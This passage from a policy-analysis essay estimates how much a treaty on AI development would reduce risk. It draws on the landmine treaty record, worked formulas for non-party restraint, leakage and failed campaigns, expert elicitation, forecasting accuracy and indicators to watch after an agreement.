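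It is easy to subtract leakage twice. Non-parties' conduct after a treaty already includes any activity that moved to them, so a figure based on their overall conduct measures s − l. Subtracting a separate l makes sense only if the AI agreement could leak in ways that the earlier treaty didn't. This applies to comparisons with the mine treaty, since computing power could move abroad much more readily than mine production did.

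### A value for s from the landmine record

The landmine record suggested that the treaty kept about one non-party a year from using mines. One non-party used them in 2021, so if that guess is right, the treaty halved the number of non-party users that year.

For the low value, I assume the treaty stopped no governments. For the high value, I assume it stopped two a year, a cut of two-thirds. The upper bound of four depends on counting governments that faced only allegations.

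But the number of governments using mines is a poor measure of harm. Myanmar counted as one user in both 2010 and 2021, yet mines now contaminate almost two-thirds of its townships, according to a Landmine Monitor 2026 co-author quoted by the Associated Press. Landmine Monitor (2025) found that casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, while it named only four non-parties as users. The norm seems to work only in small conflicts, so the reduction in users should apply only to the share of harm those conflicts cause. Nobody has measured that share. The table below assumes a middle value of 10% and a high value of 30%.

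The last discount is for AI, where breaches are harder to detect. A race for the lead in AI resembles a major war in that the government outside the treaty has a lot to gain, but the discount for large conflicts already covers this. Mines stay in the ground as evidence, whereas outsiders can't easily see what a data centre is computing. If they are half as likely to notice a breach, a government that fears only exposure expects half the penalty, and the middle value is based on the assumption that its restraint halves too. The high value has no such discount, on the optimistic assumption that employees would leak news of a large training run.

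| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-parties that the treaty keeps from using mines each year | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cut in the number of users | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| Share of the harm to which the cut applies | any | 10% | 30% |
| Cut in harm | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Multiplier for exposure | any | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value of s | 0% | 2.5% | 20% |

The middle value is close to zero and would double if small conflicts caused 20% of the harm instead of 10%, so the range is more informative. These values include the effects of both the mine campaign and the treaty, so they are too high for a government deciding whether to ratify a finished text.

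### The full example

The worked example had R = 10%, a = 0.2, q = 0.6, c = 0.7 and e = 0.5, and a formal value of 0.42 percentage points. The expanded formula is

reduction in risk = R × { a[ q·c·e + q(1−c)·v + (1−q)(s − l) ] + (1−a)·n }

With v = 0.15, s = 0.10, l = 0.05 and n = 0.01, the terms in square brackets are 0.21 for the parties that comply, 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.027 for those that don't, and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for the non-parties. They add up to 0.257, which a 20% chance of adoption reduces to 0.0514. The 80% chance of failure adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, for a total of 0.0594. Multiplying by a 10% risk gives 0.594 percentage points.

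All of these inputs are illustrative. The table compares this case with a pessimistic and an optimistic one.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| v, s, l, n | 0, 0, 0.20, 0 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0.03 |
| Formal chain | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Parties that break the rules (v) | 0 | +0.054 | +0.09 |
| Restraint by non-parties (s) | 0 | +0.08 | +0.20 |
| Leakage and backlash (l) | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0 |
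| Failed attempts (n) | 0 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Total, in percentage points | 0.26 | 0.594 | 0.95 |

The middle case sets s at 0.10, four times the 0.025 that the landmine record suggests. Someone who uses 0.10 has to believe that chip controls, or having less to copy from the leaders, would account for the difference. With s at 0.025, the total would be 0.534. The evidence for v would come from parties like Greece. According to Landmine Monitor, Greece should have destroyed its mines by March 2008 and still hasn't. It began sending them to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the process paused in 2025.

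In the middle case, a failed attempt that lowers the risk by 1% is worth as much as a treaty that lowers the non-parties' risk by 10%. The treaty fails four times out of five, and n then applies to the whole risk. The non-parties' restraint counts only in the remaining fifth of cases and affects only 40% of the risk. One point of n is therefore worth

(1 − a) / (a × (1 − q)) = 0.8 / 0.08 = 10 points of s

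If a treaty has a 5% chance of adoption, one percentage point of n is worth about 48 points of s. An n of 1% adds 0.095 points, nearly as much as the 0.105 from the formal chain. The estimate for a treaty that is unlikely to be adopted therefore depends largely on n, the effect of a failed campaign.

In the pessimistic case, leakage removes 0.16 of the 0.42 points, or 38%. An l of 0.20 means that when the parties cut their risk by 2.1 points, non-parties add back 0.8, which isn't an extreme assumption. A worse case is possible, because this one treats failed campaigns as harmless. If a failed campaign raised the risk by 2%, the total would fall to 0.10 points, and at a little over 3% the attempt would do net harm.

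### Asking experts

*Expert elicitation* means asking specialists for probabilities in a structured way. The most useful model comes from nuclear policy. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. They also estimated how much various policies would reduce that chance, how likely each policy was to be adopted, and how much likelier adoption would become if a nonprofit had $500 million to promote the policy.

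These questions correspond to R, T (the proportion by which a treaty in force cuts the risk) and a. One of the policies was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states:

| Median answer | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Risk by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Cut in the risk from the network | 25% | 15% |
| Chance of adoption | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of adoption with $500 million | 25% | 18% |
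| Implied value of the money, in percentage points | 0.125 | 0.012 |

The last row multiplies medians, so it only roughly estimates what either group would say if asked directly. In that row, the value of the money implied by the experts' answers is about ten times the value implied by the superforecasters', mostly because the two groups disagree about R.

Twenty-five of the experts also considered a treaty between the United States and Russia similar to New START. Their median estimates were a 20% cut in risk and a 20% chance of adoption, or 25% with funding. The two 20% figures happen to be very close to the invented inputs above, in which T is 21% and a is 20%.

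Like Lifland's estimates, such answers already include any indirect effects. They don't isolate the policy's own effect either, because Williams and colleagues measured how the forecast changes *conditional on* the policy happening, and a world in which rivals sign a treaty is probably safer already. Suppose the world is equally likely to be tense, with an 8% risk and a 10% chance of a treaty, or calm, with a 2% risk and a 40% chance of a treaty. The overall risk is 5%. Even if the treaty does nothing, the risk given a treaty is 3.2%, because most treaties happen in the calm world. A forecaster who answered the conditional question perfectly would therefore report a 36% cut in risk.

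This is the selection effect again, and careful wording can reduce it. The question could ask forecasters to imagine that the treaty enters into force by surprise while relations between the states stay as they are. It could also ask about each term separately, and about harm as well as benefit. Many participants in Williams and colleagues' study thought that ending the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would raise the risk, so respondents are willing to give a negative answer when the question allows one.

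The estimate of s depends heavily on which experts are asked. Most of the participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. A similar panel on AI would include few people who know how the Chinese government makes decisions, which is the knowledge needed to estimate s if China stays outside. Williams and colleagues also found that experts with more years in the field tended to expect less from the policies.

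For AI, a recent source for R is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer, see how the group answered, and revise. Assuming current trends continue, the 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, five kinds stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks. Estimating risk with and without action is the right format. However, the study's definition of catastrophe includes, for example, a loss of more than $100 billion. A treaty against uncontrollable AI aims to prevent something far worse and presumably less likely, so using these figures as R would overstate the treaty's value.

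### How good the forecasts are

A forecasting question on non-party conduct needs a date and a source that settles it, such as "Will Landmine Monitor 2030 name more than four non-parties as mine users?" In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts of this kind, made in 1988 and 1997, about which of some 20 candidates would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Three did (India, Pakistan and North Korea), all outside the NPT when they tested.

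The score was the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. The specialists also beat a formula that was given the actual frequency of such changes in advance. But specialists did no better than anyone else at forecasting whether borders would change. The study was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who mostly answered quickly on a scale with steps of 10 percentage points.

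The forecasters overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, though the specialists did so less. That bias would inflate s. Suppose forecasters expect 20% of non-parties to break a rule if there is no treaty, and 10% break it once there is one. The treaty seems to have halved violations, which makes s 50%. If the true figure without a treaty was 12%, s is only 17%. Observers can check the 10%, but they can't check the 20% because the treaty exists, so nobody finds out that the forecast was too high.

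In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that have resolved. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The group's median did much better than individuals, which is a good reason to ask many people. But the no-change rule misses any change that does occur. Applied to mines in 2021, it would have predicted one non-party state using them and missed the rise to four.

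Forecasters in the tournament also underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred on four mathematics and language tests, and specialists gave it 24.6%. If people make the same mistake about companies outside a treaty, they will underestimate how fast those companies will catch up and set l too low. A good short-term record also does not settle whom to believe about the long term, because forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on risk by 2100.

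Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats the gap between skilled forecasters and subject experts as some indication of how uncertain a forecast is, so an analyst could take the low and high values of s from the two groups' estimates. Agreement between the groups wouldn't prove much, though, because both may be relying on the same few histories.

### Ranges and sensitivity

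An analyst can replace each point value with a probability distribution. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer draws a value for every input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. This shows how widely the total could vary, but it doesn't improve the central estimate much. If the inputs are independent, the average total is exactly what the formula gives when each input is at its average.

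Suppose each of v, s, l and n has a 25% chance of its pessimistic value, a 50% chance of its middle value and a 25% chance of its optimistic value. If they vary independently, the total averages 0.60 points with a standard deviation of 0.13, and there is only a 1 in 256 chance that all four take their pessimistic values, which would give a total of 0.26. But they probably don't vary independently, because v, s and n would tend to be high together in a world where states take a norm seriously. If all four moved together perfectly, the chance of the 0.26 total would be 25%.

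Correlations between inputs can also change the average. Suppose governments are equally likely to be alarmed about AI, with a = 0.35 and s = 0.20, or relaxed, with a = 0.05 and s = 0. The averages of a and s are still 0.2 and 0.10, but restraint by non-parties is now worth 0.14 points instead of 0.08, because it occurs mostly in cases where the treaty succeeds.

*Sensitivity analysis* shows which inputs matter most. The simplest kind changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values:

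| Input | Range | Total at the worse end | Total at the better end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, chance of adoption | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| e, effect of the rules | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| n, failed attempts | 0 to 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| s, restraint by non-parties | 0 to 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| l, leakage and backlash | 0.20 to 0 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
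| v, parties that break the rules | 0 to 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

The inputs a and e, both from the formal chain, matter more than any indirect term, so an analyst with a week should probably spend most of it on them. But this ranking depends on the ranges. If n could be as low as −0.03, its difference would be 0.48, almost the same as for a. Varying one input at a time also misses combined changes, such as strict rules raising e and l together.

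It is often more useful to ask what value of an input would reverse a decision. Suppose a campaign is worthwhile if its effect is at least 0.5 points. The formal chain's estimate of 0.42 is below that threshold, and the middle case is above it. But the middle case would also drop below the threshold if a failed campaign raised the risk by even 0.2%, and nobody can estimate that increase, n, so precisely.

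### One number or two

Analysts should report the formal and indirect parts separately, along with the total. In the middle case, they would report 0.42 points from parties that comply, 0.17 from indirect effects (range −0.16 to +0.53), and 0.59 in total. Readers who distrust the indirect estimates could then drop them without redoing the analysis. Over time, separate figures would also make it possible to check whether analysts tend to overestimate indirect effects.

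There is a reasonable case against reporting the formal and indirect parts separately. Doing so makes the formal number look solid and the indirect one speculative, although the formal number would itself range from 0.21 to 0.63 as a went from 0.1 to 0.3. People also tend to quote the first number and forget the second, which would mean counting indirect effects as zero again. The split also depends on legal status, so if a non-party joins, its restraint moves from the indirect part to the formal part even if its conduct stays the same. A donor has to decide based on the total, since a point of risk matters equally whoever reduces it.

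These objections are good reasons to give the formal part a range and to print the total beside the parts, but weaker reasons to publish only the total. Readers who see only the total of 0.59 cannot tell that almost a third of it comes from the terms an advocate can inflate most easily.

### What to watch after an agreement

Once a treaty is in force, a is 1 and the term for failed attempts disappears. The value of s and l is then five times what it was when the chance of adoption was 20%, so tracking them becomes much more worthwhile. For a training cap or a ban on autonomous weapons, these are the signs to look for:

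| What to measure | Would raise s | Would raise l | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs and best models in non-parties | Growth falls below its earlier trend | Growth speeds up after the parties cut back | Hidden runs look like restraint |
| Chips and data centres in non-parties | Suppliers in party states refuse orders | Non-parties buy or rent what the parties stopped using | Export controls older than the treaty may be responsible |
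| Researchers and companies | Projects in non-parties lose staff who object | Teams and headquarters move to non-parties | Pay and visas also matter |
| Laws and budgets in non-parties | Laws copy the treaty's definitions | New subsidies aim to exploit the parties' slowdown | Governments may not enforce the laws |
| How non-parties justify their conduct | They argue that their own systems are safe | They boast of being free of the treaty | Statements cost little |
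| Autonomous weapons in non-parties | Orders require a person to approve each target | Exports rise as party states stop selling | An army can change its software when a war starts |

Observers need to start measuring before the treaty looks likely, so that they also catch early policy changes. Landmine Monitor's yearly reports are a good model, partly because they record small signs of change. The 2025 edition noted that Iran had advertised antipersonnel mines for export, which suggests that Iran no longer minds being seen as a seller, whether or not it has sold any.

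A single piece of evidence should usually move the estimate only a little. Suppose an analyst gives a 40% chance to s = 0, 40% to s = 0.10 and 20% to s = 0.25, for an average of 9%. Growth in the non-parties' largest training runs then falls below trend. If the chance of below-trend growth is 20%, 40% and 60% under the three values, the average rises to about 13%. With the treaty in force, this increase adds 0.15 points to the treaty's value. If growth had stayed on trend, the average would have fallen to about 7%.

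Indicators differ in their *value of information*, which is how much knowing the answer to a question would improve a decision. The Forecasting Research Institute has applied this kind of analysis to sets of questions about AI. Statements by non-parties are easy to collect but would rarely change what the treaty's members do. Chip orders could change it, because if a non-party's orders rise just after the members cut back, the members can tighten supply rules within months, before the chips are used for training.
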